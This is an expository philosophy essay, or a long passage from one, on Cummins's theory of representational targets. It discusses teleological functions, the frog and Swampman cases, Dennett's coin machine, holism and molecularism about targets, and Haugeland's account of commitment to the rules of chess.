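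This account cannot explain aboutness in general. Intentions are themselves about things, so deriving all targets from intentions would be circular. The account can explain a machine's targets if another theory explains the targets of the people who built it. Millikan offers such a theory. She argues that human purposes and the functions of things made to serve them are both derived proper functions, so in her view a designer's intention is one way that selection gives things functions.

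An intention may also be too imprecise to settle the question. If a programmer asked for a routine that represents "the position" and never considered whether this includes the right to castle, the intention does not determine whether a matrix that omits that right is an error.

### Which functions fix targets

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins appears to hold that teleological functions determine targets. It cites a page of "Target Fixation", the eighth chapter of his 1996 book, and the publisher's description of the book likewise calls the target a "teleological idea". One might have expected him to use causal-role functions instead, since he invented them. The encyclopedia notes that he is generally critical of teleological functions in biology. Ryder and colleagues recount that he had even argued that only artefacts have such functions, because it makes no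 sense to say that a thing is supposed to do something unless somebody made it for that purpose.

The theory needs functions of this kind. In the book's second chapter, Cummins says the machine constructs R3 in order to represent the position after M, although R3 represents something else. "In order to" here has to mean more than "in such a way as to contribute to". For the chess machine, a designer can supply the purpose. But Cummins also attributes targets to the visual system and to Pavlov's dog, which nobody designed. It is hard to see how he could mean this literally without accepting selected effects, or something close to them, for organisms.

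His comment on Fred Dretske points the same way. Dretske's 1986 formula for misrepresentation, which Cummins gives in a footnote, is roughly this:

*d's being G means that w is F if d has the function of indicating w's condition, and one way in which d performs this function is to indicate, by being G, that w is F.*

For Dretske, one thing indicates another only if it reliably goes with it. When the needle of a car's fuel gauge points to E, the gauge means that the tank is empty, because its function is to indicate the fuel level, which it does partly by pointing to E when the tank is empty. If the needle sticks at E while the tank is full, the gauge indicates nothing about the tank but still means "empty", so it misrepresents the fuel level.

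Cummins comments that error is possible here because what the gauge indicates can differ from what it has the function of indicating, and that the latter is in effect its target. The stuck gauge helps to show why Dretske's formula only comes close to defining a target. On Cummins's account, the target of the reading is the fuel level at that moment, which is full, but the formula assigns the meaning "empty". The formula's opening clause, that the gauge has the function of indicating the tank's condition, therefore comes closer to specifying a target than the meaning the whole formula defines.

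### The frog

A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. It usually catches flies, but in a laboratory it also catches pellets. Philosophers who discuss this example mostly argue about the content of the frog's brain state. Because they derive content from what the state is supposed to represent, their arguments can also apply to its target.

Suppose the content of the state is just a location, a little to the left. If the mechanism's function is to represent where food is, the state is an error when only a pellet is there. If its function is to represent where small, dark, moving things are, the state is correct, and the frog fails to get food only through bad luck.

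A causal-role analysis can support either answer. If we are explaining the frog's capacity to feed itself in a pond, the mechanism contributes by locating food. If we are explaining its capacity to hit moving things with its tongue, the mechanism contributes by locating small, dark, moving things. Both analyses are informative, and Cummins's ranking does not obviously favour either. A designer's intentions cannot settle the question, because frogs have no designer. For a naturalist, the purposes some philosophers attribute to Mother Nature can only be metaphorical.

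Jerry Fodor argued that appealing to history fails too, although it seems more promising. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond were flies, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection could not have favoured a detector of one over a detector of the other. The standard reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that selection *for* a property depends on causes. Hearts have always both pumped and thumped, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping. The same reasoning counts against flies as the target, because the ancestral frog benefited from its prey being nutritious and would have done equally well on any other nutritious insect.

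Fodor answered that some properties go together too closely for selection to distinguish them. Every triangular figure is also trilateral, for example, but people can think about one property without the other. His critics say that if two such properties have the same causal powers, they may well be one property under two descriptions, and if their powers differ, selection can distinguish them.

The frog case raises a second difficulty, which does not depend on properties going together. Selection favours a part for a whole chain of effects. A gene in an antelope might have spread because it altered the animal's haemoglobin, which increased its uptake of oxygen, which let it climb to richer pasture, which improved its health. Similarly, the frog's mechanism responded to small, dark, moving things, which led the frog to catch them and so to eat. The prey's appearance and its food value both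 help explain why selection favoured the mechanism. The history of selection rules out thumping as the heart's function, but it does not by itself settle whether the frog's mechanism is for detecting small, dark, moving things or for detecting food.

### The coin machine abroad

Daniel Dennett describes a soft-drink machine designed to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs have the same effect. Dennett then imagines sending the machine to Panama, where customers use it with quarter-balboas. These coins, at least those minted between 1966 and 1984, had the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as American quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but an American quarter would now seem to count as a slug.

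A causal-role analysis can give an answer on the first day, but the answer depends on which of the machine's capacities is being explained. If the capacity is selling drinks for legal tender in Panama, the device contributes by accepting balboas. If it is sorting pieces of metal, the device contributes by responding to a certain size, weight and composition, and balboas, quarters and good slugs are equally correct. The target is "balboa" only if the system being analysed includes the Panamanian economy.

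The designer intended the device to accept quarters, but an owner who buys it for use in Panama intends it to accept balboas. An account that bases the device's function on intentions has to say whose intention counts. Dennett mentions designers, builders, owners and users together, which works only as long as they agree.

On the selected-effect account, as Dennett applies it, the verdict depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect balboas, detecting them is now its function, and its first acceptance of a balboa is correct. If it arrived by mistake, he says, its first acceptance means nothing, and only its states after somebody has recognised its usefulness count as detections of balboas. This second verdict is questionable. A deaf ear keeps the function that earlier ears gave it, so one might expect the device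 to keep its old function too, which would make its first acceptance of a balboa an error. On a view that counts only recent selection, the device would eventually lose its old function, but hardly on the day it arrives.

Dennett thought there were better and worse ways of talking about such a machine, but no deeper fact to discover about it. Fodor and others agreed with him about the machine but insisted that human minds are different. Dennett sided with Millikan in applying the same treatment to people.

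### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference, but Swampman has no ancestors, no past and no maker.

On a causal-role account, Swampman has the same functions as Davidson, because his parts contribute the same things to the same capacities. His visual system therefore has the layout around him as its target. Some of his targets would still be missing. When Davidson tries to recall where he spent last summer, his past supplies the target. Swampman has the same mechanism but did not exist last summer, so his attempt to recall it has no target.

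On a selected-effect account, Swampman has no functions and no targets, and an account based on the designer's intention gives the same result. This has an odd consequence for Cummins, who holds that a representation's content is independent of its use. A pattern in Swampman's brain could still share its structure with an arrangement of furniture and represent it, but without a target it could be neither correct nor incorrect. Swampman would have no beliefs either, because the content of a belief requires a target as well as a represented content.

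Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main replies, one of which tries to weaken this intuition. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that its "fuel gauge" does not move with the level in its "tank". The gauge is not broken, because nobody designed it to do anything, though we might at first think it is. If we should correct that impression, perhaps we should also correct our first impression of Swampman.

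The other reply is that the intuition is irrelevant. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H2O would not be water. Likewise, if aboutness is by nature a product of history, Swampman has only something that resembles it, and we should judge the theory by how well it explains real minds.

Millikan goes further and argues that we could not reasonably expect such a creature to keep behaving sensibly. When an animal's behaviour looks rational, we expect it to continue because we suppose selection has made the animal rational. If we knew the appearance was an accident, we would expect it to stop. Millikan seems right about what an observer could expect, but the argument doesn't settle what Swampman's states are about if, by luck, he keeps behaving sensibly.

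The stronger objection concerns consciousness. If a person's experience depends only on the brain's present state, Swampman has experiences, and it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red. It is hard to deny that this seeming is about something. Some defenders of the historical view, including Dretske, deny that experience depends only on the brain's present state. Another option is to keep the idea that function grounds representation, drop the idea that history grounds function, and give Swampman functions on some other basis. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) notes that the overwhelming majority of theorists in this tradition hold both ideas.

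The table shows what each account implies about the function, and so about the general kind of target, in the three cases.

| Case | Causal role | Selected effect | Designer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog snapping at a pellet | Food, or small, dark, moving things, depending on the capacity chosen | Food, or small, dark, moving things, depending on which link in the chain counts | None |
| Coin machine newly arrived in Panama | Balboas, or any piece of metal of the right kind | Balboas if someone chose it for them; otherwise disputed | Quarters for its maker, balboas for a local buyer |
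| Swampman looking around a room | The layout around him | None | None |

All three accounts can agree about a working coin machine in the United States, where what it does, what its kind has succeeded by doing and what its makers wanted are the same. They can disagree when these differ, whether because of a move to Panama or an injury. A frog with damage to its thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Its visual system has lost the causal-role function of picking out small, dark, moving things because it can no longer do this, but it keeps the selected-effect function and is in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about kidneys. Classifying them by what they can do now would include Swampman's kidneys but exclude those of many people on dialysis.

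### Replies to the charge of indeterminacy

The frog example shows that history can leave more than one candidate for the target. One response is to say which part of the system has the history that matters. Millikan gives priority to the consumer, the system that uses the representation. The frog's prey-catching system contributed to survival only when there was food where the frog snapped, so in her view the state is supposed to represent food. Karen Neander gives priority to the mechanism that produces the state. A frog's visual system does not respond to food value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. She concludes that the state is supposed to represent something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combined the two views and proposed that the state is supposed to represent small, dark, moving food.

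Each choice has a drawback. A consumer, too, can sometimes be described in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the system controlling the frog's movements turns it towards food and also towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan's appeal to the conditions that explain the consumer's past success does more to settle which description is right, but those conditions may include too much. The frog also did better when the fly carried no disease and no crow was nearby, and nobody wants to include the absence of crows in the target. Neander's view avoids this problem, since the frog's eyes did not respond to the disease. But her view applies directly only to perception, so it would need a further explanation of how a creature can aim at things that cannot affect its senses, such as tomorrow.

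Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu sharpens the disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to watch the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Neander's account the state is supposed to represent red, while on Millikan's it is supposed to represent the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might never have met a snorf and would run happily towards a red flag planted among them. Millikan accepts this result for the brain state but, as Ryder and colleagues report, thinks the example seems strange partly because it attributes the content of a state inside the animal to the whole animal.

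It can also be indeterminate how far out in the world the target lies. Dretske discussed marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The magnets indicate where there is less oxygen by indicating the field's direction, and the history of selection includes both. Dretske suggested at one point that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing could determinately represent that thing. But this would apparently rule out error in any innate sense, and he later dropped the requirement.

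Neander answers the same problem by distinguishing means from ends. The visual system responds to a chair by responding to the light from it, so selection favoured both responses. But it favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the chair, not the reverse. This rules out the light and the retinal image as targets. It doesn't help with the bacteria, because their magnets respond to magnetism but not to oxygen.

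Carolyn Price argued instead that every part has one correct function, and proposed principles for finding it. Millikan disagrees, saying there is "never such a thing as THE proper biofunction of a biological device", because each part has a series of functions, some more immediate and some more distant. On her view, a theory of targets has to specify which of these functions it uses, but the fact that a part has several is not an objection to the theory.

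The remaining reply is to accept some indeterminacy. Dennett thinks it does no harm, and David Papineau accepts it for creatures whose minds do not separate beliefs from desires. Bergman calls this position "indeterminacy realism". He compares the indeterminacy to vagueness, argues that it would not be catastrophic for theories that derive content from function, and denies that it has to spread to human beliefs and desires. Millikan likewise thinks that the indeterminacy in what selection has favoured is local and leaves most purposes determinate within fairly narrow limits. She also warns against confusing indeterminacy with ignorance, since what an ancestral frog ate is determinate even if we never find out.

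If the frog's target is indeterminate between food and small, dark, moving things, there may be no fact about whether snapping at a pellet is an error. But when the injured frog snaps at its own leg, it makes an error on either description.

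## Why targets depend on the whole system

A frog's visual system can have the function of locating food only if another part of the frog uses the location to aim the tongue. Eyes with no connection to the rest of the body would not have that function, however much food passed in front of them. A mechanism's function therefore depends on the system around it. On Cummins's theory the function determines the target, so the target must depend on the surrounding system too. It is less obvious how much of the system matters.

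Philosophers usually discuss this kind of dependence as a question about meaning. According to atomism, a representation can have its meaning whatever other representations the creature has. Even a creature's only representation could mean *dog*, as long as it had the right connection to dogs. According to holism, what that representation means depends on its links with "animal", "bark" and, in the end, everything else the creature can think.

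In the chapter after *More about Error*, Cummins calls a scheme of representation holistic if the meaning of each of its representations depends on the meanings of all the others. His test is whether adding or removing one representation changes what the rest mean. He prefers this to Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's 1992 definition, on which a property is holistic if one thing cannot have it unless many things do. Cummins thinks some schemes are holistic by his test and others are not, so meaning in general is neither holistic nor atomistic.

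The separate claim about targets is that what a representation is supposed to represent depends on other parts of the system. This could be true even if what the representation does represent, its content, depends on none of them. The philosopher Henry Jackman points out that a holist at one level need not be a holist at every level, though people often assume so. His example is Donald Davidson, who combined holism at one level with atomism at another, since explaining aboutness and explaining how we can produce endlessly many new thoughts are different problems. Someone could likewise be an atomist about content and a holist about targets.

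### From a mechanism's function to its surroundings

The argument for holism about targets goes as follows. It is a reconstruction from what Cummins says about intenders and programming variables.

1. The target of a use of a representation is whatever that use has the function of representing.
2. The use gets this function from the intender that produced the representation.
3. An intender has its function only because of what supplies it, what reads its output and what the larger system does with the result.
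4. So the target depends on those other parts of the system.

The first two steps are Cummins's own view, and the argument depends mostly on the third. His example of the variable CURRENT_POSITION supports the third step, since a matrix stored there has the current position as its target only because of how other routines use the matrix. Suppose a programmer deleted all those routines and left only the one that writes matrices into memory. That routine would run exactly as before, but nothing in the program would use its output as a position, or as anything else.

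The three accounts of function all support the third step, though they differ about which system matters. On the causal-role account, the step is true by definition, because a function is a contribution to some capacity of the containing system. On the selected-effect account, the relevant system existed in the past. A frog's eyes have their function because they helped its ancestors survive, which they could do only by way of the ancestors' tongues and stomachs. The eyes keep that function even if the frog's own tongue is paralysed. When function comes from a designer's intention, it depends on the system the designer had in mind. A spare fuel gauge in a box is for indicating fuel, even though it is connected to nothing, because somebody designed it to be connected to a car's tank and read by a driver.

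Millikan gives priority to the user of a representation, and adds that the producer has the further function of helping with the user's job. This extends the argument further through the system, because the user's job presumably also depends on what comes after it.

### A rewired chess machine

The dependence is easier to see in an example where everything near the representation stays the same. When the game reaches P1, a routine in the chess machine copies the board into the location called CURRENT_POSITION, which then holds a matrix, R1. R1's target is the current position and its content is P1, so it is correct.

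An engineer then redesigns the rest of the program. The routines that need the current position, such as the one that lists legal moves, now look it up in a different location. LOOK-AHEAD, which works out where the sequence of moves M would lead, now looks in the old location for the position after M. The engineer leaves the old location and its name unchanged and forgets about the routine that fills it, so the machine keeps filling it with R1.

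Every step that reads R1 now treats it as the position after M. That position is P2, in which both kings have moved. So the target of R1 has changed from P1 to P2, but its content is still P1 because the matrix still puts the same pieces on the same squares. R1 was correct before the redesign and is now an error, although the pattern and its location haven't changed. As a result, LOOK-AHEAD will assess M as if the moves left both kings where they started.

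Whether LOOK-AHEAD is misreading a record of the current position or the record's target has changed depends on how the other routines use the location and what the engineer intended. If the engineer had redirected only one routine by mistake, the others would still use the location for the current position, and that routine would be reading the wrong location. But once no routine uses the location for the current position and the engineer meant it to hold something else, it is more natural to say that the target has changed, and that the routine that fills the location no longer does its job and needs rewriting.

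But this diagnosis relies on the engineer. The same rewiring changes the target if it is a redesign, but perhaps not if a memory fault caused it. On the selected-effect and designer accounts, the location would still be for the current position and the machine would be broken. On the strict causal-role account, the matrix might have no target at all. A part cannot have a causal-role function that it is unable to perform, and a routine that only copies the board cannot represent the position after a sequence of moves that nobody has played. The routine can represent the current position, but no other routine now uses the location for that.

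The example also assumes that LOOK-AHEAD reads rows and columns the same way the old routines did. If it did not, Millikan would say the content had changed as well.

### How much of the system matters

Redirecting the routines that read a location can change a target, but many other changes to the program would not. The engineer could delete the machine's library of standard openings, or add a routine that tracks the time left on the clock, and CURRENT_POSITION would still be for the current position. Even a drastic change may not affect the target. If the engineer reversed the sign of every score from the evaluation routine, the machine would play to lose, but it would still need an accurate record of where the pieces are, and a missing bishop in its matrix would still be an error.

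These cases count against strong holism about targets. By Cummins's own test, a scheme is holistic if adding one element changes all the rest, but adding a clock routine does not change what the matrix is supposed to represent. Fodor and Lepore's definition does not obviously fit either, because a very simple device may have only one mechanism with a representational function and one user of its output, and so could have only one target.

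A part can contribute to a system's larger capacity without helping to fix a given target. In the chess machine, the routine that lists legal moves has that function only because other routines choose among those moves, and those routines have their functions because of what happens to the moves they choose. These links seem to lead eventually to the machine's capacity to play chess, so a defender of the stronger view could reply that the dependence spreads through the whole system. But the links don't include every part. The library of openings also contributes to the capacity to play chess, and removing it doesn't change the target.

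Philosophers call the intermediate position *molecularism*. Molecularists about meaning think that a representation's meaning depends on some of its connections but not all of them. The argument from function supports molecularism about targets. A target depends on the mechanism that produces the representation, whatever that mechanism draws on, the parts that use its output, and enough of what happens downstream to settle what those parts are for. The number of parts varies. The target of POSITION_AFTER_M depends on one more mechanism than that of CURRENT_POSITION, because something has to supply the moves. Presumably many mechanisms use an animal's representation of the layout of its surroundings, including those that guide walking, reaching and recognition, so losing one might well leave the target unchanged.

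Targets can also depend on things outside the machine. When the coin machine moved to Panama, nothing inside it changed, but its new owner and customers gave it a different job. The system that determines a target may therefore have to include people and institutions.

In practice, though, someone studying an unfamiliar system may have to look through all of it. Nothing marks in advance which routines read a given location, and one overlooked routine could change the conclusion. Anyone who inspected only the location and the routine that fills it would miss the engineer's redesign.

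### Conceptual role semantics

Conceptual role semantics, the best-known holistic theory of meaning, identifies a representation's meaning with its role in a system's reasoning. For example, someone who cannot infer that President McKinley is dead from the fact that he was assassinated does not seem to have the concept of assassination. Some empiricist philosophers of science had earlier held a similar view, that the meaning of a word like "electron" comes from its role in the theory in which it appears.

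Cummins rejects conceptual role semantics as a theory of content, mainly because he thinks it leaves no room for error. But he has said that it is a plausible theory of targets, and the example of the rewired machine suggests why. The redesign changes what the machine does with R1. If R1's meaning were its role, the redesign would change its meaning too, and we could not say that R1 still means P1 but now misses its target. In Cummins's theory, the surrounding routines can affect the target without affecting the content.

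If roles fix targets, the standard objection to conceptual role semantics might also apply to targets. The objection is that the theory implies that people who differ in even one belief share no meanings, and so share no beliefs. Beliefs and desires form a network in which each is connected to everything that it supports or that supports it. If the content of each depends on its place in the network, adding one changes the content of all the others. Someone who learned that shrews are not mice, for example, would no longer mean the same thing by "cheese".

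There is a well-known argument that anything can bear on anything, so even distant beliefs may belong in the network. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, traces it to the way scientists revise theories. An experiment supports a statement only together with many background assumptions, and scientists may give up any of these when a prediction fails. If the meaning of a statement is what would confirm it, no statement has a meaning on its own.

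Fodor strongly disliked this conclusion. According to Jacob's *Coping with informational atomism* (2020), he thought that holism threatened the idea that psychological explanations rest on laws, and that it led to relativism. If no two people ever shared a belief, a law about everyone who believes that it is raining would apply to at most one person. The same conclusion about targets would be just as damaging, because nobody could say that two chess programs had made the same mistake about the same position, or that a vision experiment had given two people the same thing to represent.

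### What a system believes and how it works

The usual reply to the objection is that only some connections help to fix meaning. On this view, the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" counts because it is true by definition, or *analytic*, while the step from "bachelor" to "eats out a lot" doesn't count because it depends on information about bachelors, which makes it *synthetic*. But many philosophers doubt that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. Someone who always moves from "bachelor" to "unmarried" may be following a rule of inference or may be relying on a belief that all bachelors are unmarried.

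In the chapter after *More about Error*, Cummins replies that the objection confuses what a system can infer now with what its representations would enable it to infer in general. He asks us to consider every complete state the system could be in and every path from one state to another. A belief's role relative to one state consists of the paths through that state, including everything that could have led there and everything that could follow. Its full role is the collection of these relative roles for all the states in which the belief could occur. A representation by itself cannot be justified or give a reason for anything, so it has a role only through the beliefs, desires and other attitudes it makes possible.

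A role of this kind does not depend on what the system currently believes. Cummins compares it to a machine table, which lists what a machine will do in each possible state. The table fixes the role of every state but not which state the machine is in. Two systems of the same design can therefore share all their meanings even if they disagree about everything.

He admits that this reintroduces a kind of analytic–synthetic distinction, between the inferences a system can make because of how it is built and those it can make because of what it believes. But he thinks anyone who separates a system's functional architecture from its attitudes already accepts this distinction. With a fully specified computer program, one can check whether the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is part of the processing or depends on a stored belief.

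The reply works even better for targets, because the argument from function does not rely on the machine's beliefs. Two chess machines may disagree about whether the opponent's king is in the corner, but their routines read CURRENT_POSITION in the same way, so both are trying to represent the current position. If a change of belief changed the target, they would not be disagreeing about the same thing.

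For conceptual role semantics, however, Cummins's reply has a drawback. It allows systems with the same architecture to share meanings, but it is not clear that systems with different architectures can. Adding a single basic representation would change the meaning of almost everything if it made any difference to what the system could do, and Cummins notes that adding a basic process or an intender would have the same effect. People who build computer models of thought constantly add such parts and assume that the existing representations keep their meanings. Cummins says this may just be bad practice, and he is not sure that the drawback is serious.

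Two companies that write chess programs will almost never produce the same architecture. If sharing a target required sharing the whole architecture, their programs could not both be wrong about the position on the board. Molecularism avoids this result because it requires the programs to match only in the parts that fix the target. They can search for moves in quite different ways, as long as each has a mechanism whose output the rest of the program uses as the current position.

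The match can also be partial. Suppose the first program's matrix should include whether each side may still castle, because its move-listing routine reads that information there, while the second program stores it elsewhere. A matrix that shows only where the pieces are would be incomplete in the first program but complete in the second. The two targets differ but overlap, so if both matrices leave out the same bishop, they contain the same error about the pieces.

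Cummins also argues that conceptual role semantics makes explanations in terms of content trivial. This objection might seem to threaten a holistic theory of targets too. If a representation's content is just a summary of what the system does with it, then citing the content cannot explain what the system does. He compares this with chemical valence. If an element's valence were only a convenient record of which compounds it forms, it would not explain why oxygen combines with twice as much hydrogen.

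Some explanations in terms of targets are trivial in this way. If R1 has the position after M as its target because LOOK-AHEAD treats it as that position, then citing the target does not explain why LOOK-AHEAD treats it that way. But the explanation of the machine's bad judgement is not trivial. LOOK-AHEAD misjudges M because R1 represents a position other than its target, and on Cummins's theory, R1's role does not determine what it represents. This defence fails if content, like the target, comes from the role.

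### Systems that learn

A chess program's architecture normally stays the same from one game to the next. Animals and people learn, but learning often does not change what their mechanisms are for. When Pavlov's dog learned to expect food at the sound of a bell, the bell began to cause a different representation in the mechanism whose target is the expected stimulus, but that target stayed the same. If the target had changed too, the dog would not have become any better at predicting what was coming.

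*More about Error* distinguishes three kinds of learning: a system may become able to represent things it couldn't represent before, make better use of the means of representation it already has, or improve its inferences. Cummins treats a new scheme of representation as a change to the architecture, but even that need not give the system a new target. If people somehow learned to see the inside of a mask as concave, their visual systems would have gained a way to represent correctly what they were always supposed to represent, the layout in front of them. Under conceptual role semantics, the same achievement would have to count as a change in the meaning of almost everything they see.

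A more difficult case is a child who learns to play chess and begins to keep track of positions. The child may have acquired a new mechanism, which would change its architecture. Or its existing mechanisms may have combined in a new way, which would change only the information it holds. A program does something similar when it gives POSITION_AFTER_M a new target by binding M to a different move. It is hard to say which description of the child is right because nobody knows which intenders people start with. Either way, the child can now be wrong about a chess position and could not be before.

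The problem is most acute for connectionist networks. If we call the strengths of the connections at a given moment the architecture, and the activity passing through them the information, then every adjustment to the connections produces a new architecture. Someone who defended conceptual role semantics in Cummins's way would then have to say that the network's meanings change each time it learns anything, which is the result the defence was meant to avoid.

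A theory of targets can tolerate more change. Programmers can rewrite a routine line by line without changing its purpose, and a group of units might similarly keep supplying the same kind of thing to the same users while its internal connections change. The architecture can change as long as it has parts whose jobs last longer than the information they handle. Finding out whether a particular network has such parts requires studying that network. If it has none, because every unit contributes to every task, its targets may depend on the whole system in the strong sense, and retraining it for one task could change its targets in the others.

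## What a system needs before it can aim at a given thing

A chess program can aim a representation at the position after a move that nobody has made, but a frog presumably cannot. Both have mechanisms for representing things and both make mistakes, so the difference must come from the rest of their design. In the opening chapters of his 1996 book, Cummins mentions six targets that seem to need increasingly elaborate designs: edges, the local spatial layout, an expected stimulus, the current chess position, the position after an imagined sequence of moves, and a false supposition in a proof. He uses them to make separate points and does not rank them, but this order makes it easier to see what a system needs before it can aim at each one.

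### Six targets

An edge detector needs very little to be about the edges of surfaces. Suppose it responds to sharp changes in brightness, and later stages of the visual system use its output to work out the shapes of objects. This use suggests that the detector's function is to mark the edges of surfaces. If so, it makes an error when it responds to the edge of a shadow, where brightness also changes sharply. Without those later stages, there would be little reason to say that its function was to mark the edges of surfaces rather than changes in brightness.

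To represent the local layout, a system has to combine several kinds of information. A box one metre wide, seen from ten metres away, takes up as much of the visual field as a box three metres wide seen from thirty. The image alone therefore cannot show which box is there. The system needs an independent estimate of distance, perhaps from comparing the views of two eyes, and a way of using it to scale the image:

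width ≈ visual angle (in radians) × distance

With this addition, the system can have the sizes of objects as targets even though those sizes stay the same while the image changes.

Pavlov's dog expects food that has not arrived yet, so that food cannot cause the dog's "food" representation. The dog needs to hold predictions separately from its record of what is happening now, and its other systems have to use those predictions differently, for instance to salivate rather than to start chewing. If the dog had only one place for both, it could not expect food while hearing a bell. It would represent either the bell or, mistakenly, food that was already there.

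A chess position differs from a layout in another way. If players lose a rook and use a bottle cap instead, the position stays the same. Two boards can also have the same pieces on the same squares but be in different positions, because on one of them White has moved the king and moved it back, and so can no longer castle, which you couldn't tell by inspecting the board. A system that aims at chess positions therefore has to ignore what the pieces are made of, keep some record of earlier moves, and have parts that use this information to work out what the rules permit.

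To consider the position after an imagined sequence of moves, the machine also needs a working space separate from its record of the board. Otherwise it would overwrite the record whenever it considered a move, and go on as if somebody had made that move. It needs rules for calculating what each move would change. It also needs a mechanism that supplies the moves, nested inside the mechanism that represents the resulting position. No sensor can check the result, because the position may never occur.

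In a proof by contradiction, the target may be something impossible. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction begins by supposing that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. If a = 2c, then b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the supposition that a and b have no common factor. A system that gives this proof must be able to represent the negation of the conclusion and reason from it without believing it. It must also drop the supposition when it reaches the contradiction, or it would come to believe that √2 is a fraction.

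### Haugeland on holding the pieces to the rules

In *Having Thought* (1998), the philosopher John Haugeland argued that perceiving something as a chess position, rather than merely as an arrangement of objects, takes more than reacting differently to different things. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* opens with the passage in which he gives his reasons. One can describe the same reaction as a response to any of several things, but a perceiver recognises something definite. Recognition can also be mistaken in a way that a mere response cannot. According to Haugeland, the object of recognition is definite only because it determines whether the recognition is right or wrong.

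*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* sets out in detail his account of how an object can do this. The account divides a chess player's abilities into two kinds. *Mundane skills* are the abilities needed to play, such as recognising a rook, telling a diagonal move from a straight one, or seeing that a king is in check. *Constitutive skills* are abilities to tell whether what the player finds using mundane skills agrees with the standards that make the game chess.

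Suppose White has one bishop left and has never promoted a pawn. Ten moves ago a player saw that bishop on a light square, and now the player sees it on a dark one. Neither observation is suspicious by itself. They conflict only because bishops move diagonally and so stay on squares of one colour. The player should conclude that one of the observations was mistaken, somebody knocked the piece, or somebody made an illegal move.

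Haugeland thought that our knowledge of ordinary objects works in the same way. A person sees what looks like a deer in a distant field, walks closer and sees a cow. The two observations conflict only if the person also holds that deer do not turn into cows. Several clear views of a cow then together show that the one view of a deer was wrong. He would answer the disjunction problem the same way. The person who called distant cows "deer" did not simply mean *deer or distant cow*, because the person's own standards count those uses as mistakes.

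But the standards can expose mistakes only if the person keeps to them. Someone who decided, on seeing the cow, that deer must turn into cows would never find an error. So Haugeland required *commitment*. When something seems to violate a standard, the player must try to find out what went wrong and fix it, and must give up the game if this keeps failing. The standards apply to the player's own observations and moves as well as to the pieces.

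He also required that the player be able to recognise a violation if one happened. In chess, each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 13⁶⁴, about 2 × 10⁷¹, conceivable arrangements. After White's first move, the rules allow only 20 of them. A player who can recognise the others could in principle discover that the pieces were not behaving as chess pieces should. But a program that received each opening move as a number from 1 to 20, taken from a list of legal moves, could never detect a violation because it would have no way of representing one.

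On Haugeland's account, this is what makes chess positions objective. Everyone watching a game could mistake a bishop for a pawn, even if they looked carefully by the usual standards, and the way the piece later moved could show that they were all wrong. By contrast, a gesture is a greeting if everyone in a community treats it as one, so they cannot all be consistently wrong about it.

In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland extended these demands. He called intentionality *derivative* when something gets it from something else that already has it, and *original* otherwise. He thought original intentionality requires a willingness to take responsibility, and he used science to explain its two forms. Scientists ordinarily have to care whether theory and observation agree, and work to remove any conflict. Some of them, at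 least sometimes, must also face the possibility of giving up the whole theory.

He was "quite confident" that computers could not take this kind of responsibility, even if they performed well. His reason was that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, while a computer cannot refuse to execute whichever program has the highest priority. He considered it absurd to reply that a person who refuses, out of conscience, to follow a rule is just following another rule with a higher priority.

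### Cummins's response

Cummins responded in "Haugeland on representation and intentionality", an essay in *Philosophy of Mental Representation* (2002), edited by Hugh Clapin, and Haugeland replied in the same volume. The response below is reconstructed from the theory of targets in Cummins's 1996 book.

In Cummins's narrow sense of "intentionality", a system would need a mechanism whose function is to represent chess positions in order to perceive them as such. Haugeland's theory would describe how a system must be organised for one of its mechanisms to have this function. The theory would not have to explain what the mechanism's representations mean. On Cummins's view, their meaning does not depend on whether anyone using them cares about chess.

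Cummins can accept much of Haugeland's account on these terms. If no part of a machine used the rules of chess, it would be hard to say why its matrix was supposed to represent a chess position rather than an arrangement of wooden objects. Both philosophers also start from error. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately the same as asking how there can be a difference between right and wrong that depends on the things themselves. Cummins's target plays a similar part, because a representation has to match its target to be correct.

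Cummins and Haugeland disagree about whether the system has to treat its errors as errors. A chess machine that wrongly registers a stalemate never detects that its matrix was wrong. Cummins thinks this does not matter, because the matrix still fails to match what it had the function of representing. Haugeland thinks that a system that cannot hold its own findings to a standard does not itself perceive chess positions at all, and that any standard its matrix fails to meet must come from somebody else.

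Cummins also has a reason to avoid making commitment a condition of having targets. He thinks it is circular to define representation in terms of thought, and defining targets in terms of commitment risks the same circularity. A commitment to the standards of chess seems to be an attitude about chess. If a player needed this attitude before aiming at any chess position, we would still have to explain how the attitude came to be about chess.

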